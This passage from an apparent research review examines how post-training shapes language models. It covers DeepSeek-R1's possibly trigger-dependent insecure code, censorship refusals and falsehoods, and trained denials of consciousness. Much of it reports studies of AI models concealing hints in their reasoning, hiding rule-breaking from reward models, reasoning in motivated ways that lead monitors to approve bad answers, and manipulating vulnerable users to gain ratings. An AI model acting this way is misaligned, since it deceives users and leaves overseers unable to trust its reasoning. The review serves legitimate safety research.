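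The first of these tests was too small to settle much. With 100 answers per condition, the standard error of a difference between 19% and 27% is about 6 points, so the test would probably have missed CrowdStrike's effect even if the effect is real. The judge also rated about 85% of the control code as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to make it worse. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19%, so the tasks or the standard for judging code vulnerable must have been very different. The test with 282 samples is more informative. If each condition had that many, the test had a better-than-even chance of detecting an 8-point effect but would usually miss a 4-point one.

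The attempt therefore makes a large, general effect less likely but does not rule out a small one. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither researcher had a background in security. The refusals also differed. R1 refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In the replication, it solved problems normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and refused only when the prompt linked the company to a "terrorist group".

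### Why the code might get worse

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that a possible cause is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious advice on unrelated questions. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) puts the share of misaligned answers at about 20%, up from none.

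CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training would teach R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association would then produce bad code. The company has not tested this. The pattern also differs from the original experiment, because R1's code is good when the trigger words are absent. On the figures Uren cites, 19% of that code is vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open model. Emergent misalignment could explain this only if it depended on the trigger words.

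The Islamic State result suggests a simpler explanation. Text from almost every country condemns the group, so a model could learn a bad association in pretraining, without any political training. But the 42.1% vulnerability rate is hard to interpret because R1 refused 61% of all requests for Islamic State. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the vulnerability rate probably excludes refusals. If R1 refused requests involving control systems as often as other requests, the rate is based on about 100 answers. The tasks R1 agreed to do may also not be typical.

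The Washington Post's report raises two more possibilities. DeepSeek may be sabotaging such code under government direction, or the training data may contain poorer code from regions such as Tibet. The second possibility would again be an effect of pretraining.

Results for a smaller model also count against CrowdStrike's explanation. The company says a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs often had even more extreme biases than R1. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) dropped that model from its study of censorship because the model stated falsehoods much less often than R1. If political training caused the insecure code, the less censored model should write less of it. The smaller model may have picked up R1's associations without its denials, but this would need separate evidence.

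### Full plans that end in refusals

R1's refusals show the opposite pattern. CrowdStrike read the reasoning R1 wrote before refusing to write code for Falun Gong. R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive and that helping might break a policy, then decided to focus on the technical side. It wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but then replied with a one-sentence refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, this behaviour must come from the weights.

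In these cases, the restriction seems to take effect late. R1 wrote a complete plan in its reasoning and then refused in its answer, as we would expect if training a model to refuse puts little pressure on its reasoning. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many refusals followed a complete plan, and a written plan doesn't prove that the internal computation was unaffected. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that R1 is generally unable to work on the restricted subject.

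Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, then compared its reasoning with its answers. R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 topics. For another 72, or 11.1% of the total, its reasoning contained at least one of the topic's key words but its answer contained none. This happened more often with specific events than with general themes, and most often with topics about legal institutions, politics and history. It never happened with topics about technology or the environment.

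These results suggest that R1's reasoning often addresses a subject that its answer avoids, but the method has weaknesses. The researchers used DeepSeek's online service, where an outside filter could have replaced some answers, and four of the twelve empty responses came with an error message from the service. Counting key words can also mislead, since an answer may discuss a protest without repeating the words in the prompt. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced a mismatch. But even if the true rate for such topics were 11%, a sample of 20 would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing none.

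### False answers that survive reasoning

Qwen models are a better test of denial because they often state falsehoods about restricted topics instead of refusing to answer. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models answered many of the questions falsely but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests they had the relevant knowledge. When asked to judge whether their own answers were true, the censored models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

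The models failed to recite the facts about Tiananmen, which is the restricted output, but they mostly succeeded at judging claims about the same subject, which is an analytic task. Training had therefore left much of their ability to evaluate these claims in place. As with the shopping assistant, though, this shows only what a model can work out when asked.

Turning on the reasoning mode did not significantly change how honest the models were. If they repeated the official line only because they answered quickly, reasoning first should have made them more honest. The reasoning may also have followed the restriction, or the final answer may have overridden the reasoning, as in R1's refusals. Scores for the answers alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The comparison rests mainly on the larger model, Qwen3-32B, because the smaller model wrote out its reasoning even with the mode off.

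The researchers also chose their questions from the 100, out of 960, that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. This suits a study of falsehoods, so the results don't show how often the model is dishonest about Chinese politics in general.

### Models that deny being conscious

Many developers discourage their models from claiming to be conscious, partly because such claims can feed users' delusions. DeTure, an independent researcher who co-wrote the paper with Anthropic's model Claude, measured how common the resulting denials are across 115 models and 4,595 conversations. In each conversation, DeTure asked a model which creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, had it respond to that prompt, and then asked it to describe what that had been like.

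Models denied having preferences at the start of 11.4% of the conversations and denied having experiences at the end of 18.0%. The rates varied greatly between developers. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied each in 82% to 95% of conversations, while Meta's Llama models almost never denied either. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations and having experiences in 85%. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not automatically produce these denials.

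DeTure argues that the training removes words such as "consciousness" without changing the ideas behind them. Models that denied having preferences still chose prompts about thresholds, archives and erasure, which a language model described as disguised writing about consciousness. But there is no matching analysis of prompts from models that made no such denial, and they may choose these themes just as often. The models that denied having preferences also chose prompts openly about consciousness less often, 30.8% of the time compared with 53.2% for the other models. This could mean that training changed their choice of subject as well as their vocabulary, but the classifier relied partly on key words, so it cannot separate the two.

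The paper also predicts, without testing it, that trained denial will distort other judgments, such as advice on whether a patient's reported pain warrants an anaesthetic.

### Animals, God and the supernatural

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tested for effects on other subjects in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, a preprint posted on 30 July 2026. They compared each of three small chat models with two altered versions of it. In one version, they suppressed a pattern of activations linked to refusing harmful requests, as a stand-in for a model without safety training. In the other, they strengthened a pattern linked to claiming consciousness, using affirmations and denials of consciousness that Chua and colleagues had released with *The Consciousness Cluster*, a study of models that claim to be conscious.

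The models rated how much of a mind various things have on a scale from 0 to 10, answering questions such as whether a car has free will and whether a cheetah experiences emotions. The table shows each model's average in the three conditions, in that order, alongside averages from 500 Americans who answered in 2023. The last two rows use scales of 0 to 3 and 1 to 6.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | People |
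|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness | 5.34 → 6.29 → 7.61 | 1.88 → 7.56 → 7.28 | 0.00 → 0.15 → 5.98 | – |
| Animals | 6.23 → 6.63 → 7.35 | 3.02 → 5.99 → 8.04 | 2.92 → 4.12 → 7.21 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 5.65 → 6.41 → 7.20 | 0.75 → 4.54 → 6.59 | 0.83 → 2.16 → 7.04 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 4.84 → 5.78 → 7.14 | 0.82 → 3.81 → 7.14 | 0.01 → 1.25 → 6.02 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, wind and the like | 5.73 → 6.52 → 7.32 | 0.76 → 4.66 → 7.36 | 0.41 → 1.61 → 6.33 | 2.36 |
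| Humans | 6.91 → 7.27 → 7.58 | 6.64 → 7.96 → 6.79 | 7.72 → 7.77 → 6.84 | – |
| Supernatural beings and practices | 1.73 → 1.95 → 2.06 | 1.10 → 1.82 → 2.01 | 0.78 → 1.12 → 2.27 | – |
| Belief in God | 4.13 → 4.66 → 4.41 | 5.00 → 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.55 → 4.82 → 5.48 | – |

Both interventions raised ratings for everything except humans, whose ratings did not change consistently. Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model not to claim that it has a mind also makes it less likely to attribute minds to animals and nature, and less likely to express religious belief.

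The baselines offer some support for the proposed mechanism. Llama, which hardly denied its own consciousness, rated animals almost exactly as people did, while the two Gemma models denied being conscious and rated animals far lower. But these are only three models, and Gemma-2-9B is a counterexample. Suppressing the refusal pattern raised its rating of animals by 1.2 points but raised its rating of its own consciousness only from 0.00 to 0.15, so something other than a change in what it claimed about its own consciousness must have raised the animal ratings. The preprint acknowledges that it has not tested whether denial of consciousness is the cause.

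The ratings don't clearly move closer to human ratings either. Across animals, chatbots, technology and nature, Gemma-2-9B's average distance from the human scores fell from 2.2 to 1.0 when the researchers suppressed the refusal pattern, but Llama's rose from 2.4 to 3.1. Strengthening the consciousness pattern moved all three models further from the human scores, to distances between 3.4 and 4.0. Every group of things, from cars to humans, then had an average rating between 6 and about 8. A model that had started answering "about 7" to every question would produce much the same numbers. Asking the models to rate plainly false claims unrelated to minds, such as that mountains can swim, could rule this out.

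The claim about human likeness has better support from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Kim and colleagues used 95 of its questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the models', which is lower when the answers are more alike, fell by 0.31 when they suppressed the refusal pattern and by 0.83 when they strengthened the consciousness pattern, with improvements in all five areas. Reported happiness, satisfaction, hope and optimism also rose. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' sense of control over their lives rose from 0.10 to 0.18 with the refusal pattern suppressed and to 0.46 with the consciousness pattern strengthened, compared with 0.54 for people.

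As in the comparison by Binz and colleagues, confidence affects the score, so a model can score better just by becoming less sure. But some opinions did change sides. On whether there is life after death, the average went from −0.73 to −0.07 and then to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61.

### Changed opinions or changed reasoning

A model whose answers about ghosts change may be speaking as a different character without having changed how it reasons. An assistant that presents itself as software has little reason to say that it controls its life or believes in God, whereas one that speaks as a person can repeat the answers people usually give. Geoff Keeling, who co-wrote the preprint, suggested something similar in Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*, where he said it was unsurprising that a model pushed so hard towards a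 human point of view gives human-like responses.

Accuracy did not clearly change on the tests closest to reasoning. Suppressing the refusal pattern lowered it by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points on one test of inferring what characters think and want, raised it by 0.2 points on another, and left it unchanged on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Strengthening the consciousness pattern had no significant effect on these tests either. The MMLU result was partly by design, because the researchers chose a strength that kept MMLU accuracy within 4 points of the original. They did not use the tests about characters' minds to choose the strength, so those results are better evidence. They also mention, without giving figures, that suppressing claims of consciousness did make the models available when they began worse at such tests, and that this changed with newer releases.

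In the preprint's comparison of Llama-3-8B before and after post-training, the angle between the activation pattern for refusing harmful requests and the one for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°. So the model came to represent attributing a mind a little more like complying with a harmful request. The same analysis found no significant change for correct inferences about what characters think, or for questions about physical properties such as a robot's durability. This makes it less likely that the shift merely reflects a change in how the model says yes or no. But the comparison doesn't isolate preference training from the rest of post-training, and it covers only one model, whose ratings of animals were already close to people's.

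An experiment on reasoning would have to give the models evidence to weigh. Researchers could describe a study in which injured fish give up food to reach water containing a painkiller, then vary the number of fish and the quality of the controls. If training had changed only a model's opinion, the model might start with a lower estimate of the probability that fish feel pain, but still raise it when the study is better. If training had changed how the model reasons about the subject, it might respond too little to better evidence, or criticise only studies that suggest fish feel pain.

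Researchers could also trace the restriction through training. DeTure found denial rates of 82% to 87% in OLMo 2, which has public checkpoints from each training stage. Running the fish experiment on the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether the denials and any change in how the model weighs evidence appear at the same stage, and whether that stage is preference training.

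## What written reasoning shows

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can read both its answer and how it seems to have reached it. The two can differ, as when DeepSeek-R1 planned code in detail and then refused to supply it. If the reasoning changes after preference training, the model may be reaching its conclusions in a new way or only explaining them differently.

### Reasons that follow the reward

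An early sign of such a change came from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used the KTO algorithm to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of these users gave it good ratings when it encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice.

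The model wrote no reasoning during this training. Afterwards, the researchers let it think in a hidden scratchpad before it replied, and compared its reasoning when the same user was gullible and when the user was independent. Thinking first almost never led the model to reconsider. It nearly always justified the encouragement by appealing to the user's own well-being, and it sometimes misread the user's situation to make the case. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

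The training contained no written reasoning to reinforce, so the change must have come through weights that produce both replies and reasoning. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model carried the justifications it had learned to give users over into its reasoning. They read examples but did not measure how much the reasoning had changed.

### Training that conflicts with later instructions

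Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, measured the change in a model that reasoned in writing throughout its training. They also used Llama 3 8B Instruct and KTO. One of their datasets offers a choice between a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. For example, a problem might offer $50 for certain or an even chance of $120. The risky option has the higher expected value in only some problems. A second dataset offers a choice between a reward now and a larger one later.

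The researchers trained four models, each to prefer one option in one dataset. They trained a fifth to comply with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful questions.

Training took ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to each of about 230 prompts. For the choices, a program gave a response 1 point if it recommended the favoured option and 0 if it didn't. For the harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied. KTO then used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the good example and the lowest-scoring as the bad one. The model lost points for a badly formatted response, but no reward depended on how well it reasoned. By the earlier gradient argument, such training can still strengthen whatever reasoning tends to come before a rewarded choice.

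Howe and Carroll then tested each model on about 60 new prompts, using a list of principles to tell it to do the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, they told the model trained to prefer immediate rewards to choose larger, later ones. All five models followed the principles less and less as training went on.

The models rarely dismissed the principles openly and more often reinterpreted them. One model was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate reward, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to change.

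The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and a description of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The ratings rose over training in all five settings.

One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the model trained to prefer immediate rewards. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. With the scale reduced to two categories (1–2 and 3–5), Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of a maximum of 1.

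The results for the safe and risky options are the most informative. Both models started from the same weights and saw the same kind of problem, but training rewarded caution in one and risk in the other. The first came to argue for caution when its instructions called for risk, and the second did the reverse. Neither a general weakness at reasoning about probabilities nor one option being easier to defend would explain why the models argued in opposite directions.

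### Did the arguments change, or only the conclusions?

In the main test, the model had to answer which response was correct before it went through the principles. If a model always defended its first answer, its reasoning would look more motivated as training changed that answer, even if its way of arguing stayed the same.

Howe and Carroll also tried instructions that simply told the model to follow the principles. With these, the models complied more often on average, but compliance still fell over training in most settings, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. So the order of the questions can't explain the whole effect.

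A further test would compare only the responses that broke the principles. If Gemini rated those from the first and tenth rounds as equally motivated, training would have changed how often the model reached a forbidden conclusion, but not how it argued for one.

The same comparison would address a weakness in the ratings. The reasoning Gemini rated often indicated its conclusion, so Gemini may have rated it as motivated partly because that conclusion broke the principles. Consistent with this bias, the share of fully genuine reasoning fell closely with compliance. The human ratings don't rule out the bias, since people can make the same mistake, and they cover only one round of one setting.

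The experiment also used a single small model and ran each condition once, so the results have no error bars. All the training data pushed in one direction, and the test was designed to oppose it. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading laboratory would train on data so completely at odds with its own instructions, and they ask what would happen if only 5% of the responses were bad. Their results show that rewarding a verdict can produce motivated reasoning, but not how often ordinary preference training does so.

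Motivated reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected, which matters for developers who monitor written reasoning for misconduct.

### Honest records of bad reasoning

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Howe and Carroll stress that faithful reasoning can still be motivated. In the snack box example, a model might favour a positive verdict from the start, look for points that support it, and write them all down. Its written reasoning would then be faithful even though the process it reflects was biased.

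A different model might settle on "profitable" because of the seller's tone, then write a calculation that leaves out the shipping cost and ends in a profit. The calculation would look like the source of the verdict but would have played no part in it. The text reveals a flaw in how the model reasons in the first case, but little about how the model reached its verdict in the second. A reader who sees only the text can't always tell these cases apart.

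The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since reasoning that mentions the hint could still leave out other causes. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), an early Anthropic paper, found that reasoning became less faithful on most tasks as models grew larger and more capable.

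Written reasoning is better evidence when the model can't reach the answer without it. Emmons and colleagues proposed this idea, and Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested it on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave each model science questions it could usually answer correctly, with a hint that led to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the wrong answer, while complex hints gave a formula for it, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting from zero. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

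All eleven models followed simple hints more often than expected by chance, and often didn't mention the hint. For most models, complex hints reduced how often they followed the hint without mentioning it to near the level expected with no hint. These models may have been unable to work out the hint without writing it out, or less willing to use it once they had to spell it out.

Models have more opportunity for motivated reasoning when they can solve a task without writing out the steps. Howe and Carroll believe their tasks don't require written reasoning, and subtracting 34 from 30 probably doesn't either. They suggest testing whether motivated reasoning also declines on tasks that do require written reasoning.

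### When the reward model reads the reasoning

The reward in Howe and Carroll's experiment put no direct pressure on the reasoning, but other forms of preference training do, because the judge reads the reasoning together with the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what happens when such a judge penalizes reasoning that admits to breaking an instruction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told the model not to use them. In a second task, they asked the model to choose a pronoun for a person in a sentence without relying on stereotypes about professions.

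A reward model can detect whether a response admits to using the solution, but not whether the model used it. The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones when they admitted breaking the rule. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to use the solution without mentioning it.

To find out how much the model relied on the solution, the researchers replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem. Even before any further training, the model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the right solution in its prompt, while the share of responses in which it admitted using the solution differed by only 1.6 points.

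The researchers then used DPO to train the model on the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model. They made eight comparisons, covering both tasks, two reward models and two ways of generating answers. In seven, DPO made the forbidden information affect the answers more, while the model's admissions of using it increased less or became rarer.

Selecting responses without any training gave more mixed results. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But a reward model that recognises good algebra would raise accuracy anyway, and the benefit of having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. In the pronoun task, selection clearly made the answers depend more on the profession, which the model was supposed to ignore. The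 profession's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model evidence of whether the answer had depended on the forbidden information. This made misleading explanations less common, which suggests that they had arisen partly because the reward model lacked this evidence.

### Hints at each stage of Olmo 3

These experiments add a new round of training to a finished chat model. Dhoot and colleagues studied a real training pipeline by testing four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with hints. Each hint was a wrong answer placed in a block of metadata above the question. They chose 100 MMLU-Pro questions that every checkpoint answered correctly at least half the time, and collected 20 responses to each. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the reasoning mentioned relying on the planted answer.

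The last two columns give the rise in the share of responses that chose the planted answer, compared with prompts without a hint. The concealment figures are also corrected for answers the model would have given anyway.

| Checkpoint | Took the hint | Concealed it, among those that took it | Rise when answering at once | Rise when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 78% | 11 points | 4 points |
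| After SFT | 19% | 43% | 30 points | 19 points |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | 9 points | 11 points |
| After RLVR | 10% | 51% | 19 points | 7 points |

SFT made the model more likely to take the hint and more open about doing so. DPO made it less likely to take the hint but more likely to conceal it when it did. RLVR reduced hint-taking further without significantly changing concealment.

The base model's figures are weak evidence because it often rambled or answered before reasoning. In Dhoot's forum version of the study, 85% of the base model's "concealing" responses rambled without engaging with the metadata.

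The transcripts suggest that the reasoning changed at the DPO stage. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the one planted in the metadata, and gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it more often reinterpreted the question, or changed a constant or a minus sign without saying so, until the calculation produced the planted answer. Dhoot's forum version reports these patterns in 63% and 42% of the responses examined, with some responses showing both. Another language model, Claude, estimated these shares, and Dhoot judged them consistent with a manual reading.

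DPO seems to have raised the concealment rate mostly by removing cases in which the model would have admitted taking the hint. Because the rate counts only responses in which the model took the hint, it would then rise even if the model hid nothing new. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all responses in which the model took the hint and concealed it, which is about 8% after SFT and 9% after DPO. The share in which it took the hint openly fell from about 11% to 6%. These figures are rough because of the correction for chance.

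The forum post also concludes that reasoning made the DPO checkpoint more likely to take the hint, but the difference is only 2 points, and the post does not mark it as statistically significant. The hint's effect on immediate answers changed more, falling from 30 points to 9 at the DPO checkpoint, so there was less hint-taking for reasoning to prevent.

The "concealed" category is also broad. After RLVR, 76% of its responses still named the planted metadata, up from 48% after SFT. Many cited a "success rate" listed beside the planted answer instead of the answer itself. A reader of such a response would have a good chance of noticing that the metadata had influenced it.

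*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The openness seen after SFT may therefore be a habit copied from those models. The DPO stage used about 200,000 of the strong-model and weak-model pairs described earlier. If the larger version followed the same recipe, DPO trained that model to reason more like a strong model than a weak one, and no judge rewarded it for hiding the hint.

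A smaller check with 60 GPQA questions gave similar but noisier results. All this evidence comes from one model family and one kind of hint. The preprint calls itself a case study and makes no claim about post-training in general.

Another measure of Olmo 3 moved in the opposite direction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. The score rose through post-training in both the Instruct and Think versions, at both sizes tested. The two results are compatible because an explanation can describe how a model usually handles a type of question, and so help to predict its other answers, while leaving out a hint that changed the answer being explained.

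Training stages other than preference training can also make reasoning harder to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on outcomes, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not attribute the change to any stage of training.

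### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave this item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the thought itself.

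Some thoughts contained an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans. Others contained a plausible one, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out. The table shows the percentage of lists that included the expected item and the percentage of explanations in which the model gave the real reason.

| Model | Included, no inserted thought | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
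|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The prompt was the same in every case, so the inserted thought must have caused the change in the lists. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer rather than only explain it afterwards. But the inserted text stated a decision ("NO Einstein"), and carrying out a decision is easier than following an argument. The results don't show how much a model depends on each step of a calculation it wrote itself. The lists also have no single correct answer, so nothing in the task would lead the model to reject the thought.

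The explanations show that a model can be influenced by its reasoning and still misreport it. All three models gave the plausible reason more often than the extreme one, and otherwise tended to give a made-up but respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. A model trained to give acceptable replies might well behave like this. However, Hao and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether preference training is responsible. Their criterion for counting an admission was also strict, since an explanation had to restate the inserted reason and present it as the model's own.

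### Exchanging reasoning between checkpoints

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared the SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on adding numbers of up to six digits. Dalton gave one checkpoint the reasoning that another had written and asked for the final answer. This separates a model's skill at writing useful reasoning from its skill at using it.

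All three checkpoints were about equally accurate when given the same reasoning. They were more accurate with reasoning from the RLVR checkpoint than with reasoning from the SFT or DPO checkpoint. On this task, then, the later training changed the reasoning the model wrote more than its ability to use reasoning, and the gain appeared after RLVR rather than after DPO.

In a second experiment, Dalton stopped the model from attending to one step of its reasoning, such as "carry the 1", and measured how its predictions changed. The importance of step *i* is

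$$I(i)=\max\Big(\max_{j>i}K(i,j),\;K_{\text{ans}}(i)\Big)$$

Here *K*(*i*, *j*) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the tokens of a later step *j* with and without access to step *i*, and *K*_ans is the same quantity for the final answer. A high score means that a later step or the final answer depends on step *i*, though step *i* may not make the answer more accurate.

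Steps that used a carried digit scored higher after DPO and after RLVR than after SFT, while steps that repeated the problem or formatted the text scored low at every stage. DPO therefore seems to have made the model's predictions depend more on the important parts of its reasoning, without making that reasoning more useful. Depending on a written step helps only if the step is right, since the model may carry a mistake forward.

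When the RLVR checkpoint wrote a new continuation, blocking a single use of a carried digit did little more damage than blocking a random step. Blocking both the step that produced the digit and the step that used it did more damage than blocking a random pair. The model could probably recover the digit from nearby text as long as one of the two steps remained. In any test that removes a single sentence, the answer may therefore survive even though the model relied on what the sentence said. Blocking both steps also disturbed other digits, so the damage can't come only from losing the carry.

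The comparison between stages is limited because the data changed along with the training method, the differences were smaller for subtraction, and Dalton analysed only responses that reached an answer. Addition also gives a model no reason to favour one result over another, so the experiment does not directly test motivated reasoning.

Researchers could, however, test where the bias lies by giving the snack box seller's hopeful message to the checkpoints just before and just after preference training, then having each one give a verdict based on the other's reasoning. If the later checkpoint's reasoning produces a favourable verdict whichever checkpoint reads it, the bias is in the written reasoning. If the later checkpoint calls the plan profitable even after reading the earlier one's correct subtraction, the bias is in how it turns reasoning into a verdict. They could then correct the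 subtraction in the later checkpoint's own reasoning and let it continue. The verdict should change if it depended on the faulty arithmetic, but a model that was going to give a favourable verdict anyway might produce another reason for it.

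## What probes find inside trained models

A model that calls a losing business plan profitable may have worked out the loss and ignored it, or may never have worked it out. Researchers often can't tell which happened from the model's written reasoning. They can also look for evidence by applying probes to the model's activations, even before it has written anything.

### Fitting a probe and moving it between models

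To fit a probe for truth, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India" and a false counterpart that puts it in the United States. They run each statement through the model and record its activations *h* at one layer and one token, often the last. The simplest probe uses the truthfulness direction described earlier, a difference between two averages:

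$$t=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along *t*, and classifies it as true if the score passes a cut-off. Logistic regression, a common alternative, finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones. Both are linear probes because they compute the score as a weighted sum of activations.

The researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about another subject, so a probe that has only learned something about cities will fail. They report either accuracy or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

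A post-trained model has the same layers as its base model, so researchers can fit a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the post-trained one. They also need to fit a second probe on the post-trained model for comparison.

| Frozen base probe | Refitted probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property is still decodable along much the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The property is still decodable, but the direction has changed |
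| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe can no longer recover the property |

A frozen probe can also lose accuracy simply because training shifts all activations by the same amount, which may put true and false statements on the same side of the cut-off. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the statements.

The pattern in the middle row occurs in practice. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that after training with GRPO, a probe could still separate reasoning tasks from factual recall, but the direction that separated them had changed substantially. If a probe trained on the original model fails on the GRPO-trained one, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the distinction.

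### Truth, refusal and stored facts

Du and colleagues ran the transfer test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of simple statements. They fitted each probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth. The table shows percent accuracy for the Llama base model and Meta's chat version.

| Subject of the statements | Base model, own probe | Chat model, own probe | Chat model, base model's probe |
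|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On average, the base model's probe was slightly more accurate on the chat model than the chat model's own probe. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activations also switched the chat model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction. The base model's direction is therefore decodable in the chat model and also affects its answers.

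Refusal gave a different result. For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The Llama chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may capture little more than the difference between harmful and harmless text.

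The change was less complete in a Llama model whose only post-training was Tülu 3's SFT. Adding the base model's direction made this model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not make the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Du and colleagues also used the replacement experiment described earlier to map where each model stored facts. Across seven datasets, the maps for the Llama base and chat models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. These correlations probably exaggerate the similarity, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which erased small differences. Values at individual locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale.

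Activations from the base model almost always worked when moved into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old ways of representing facts and added new ones that the base model could not use.

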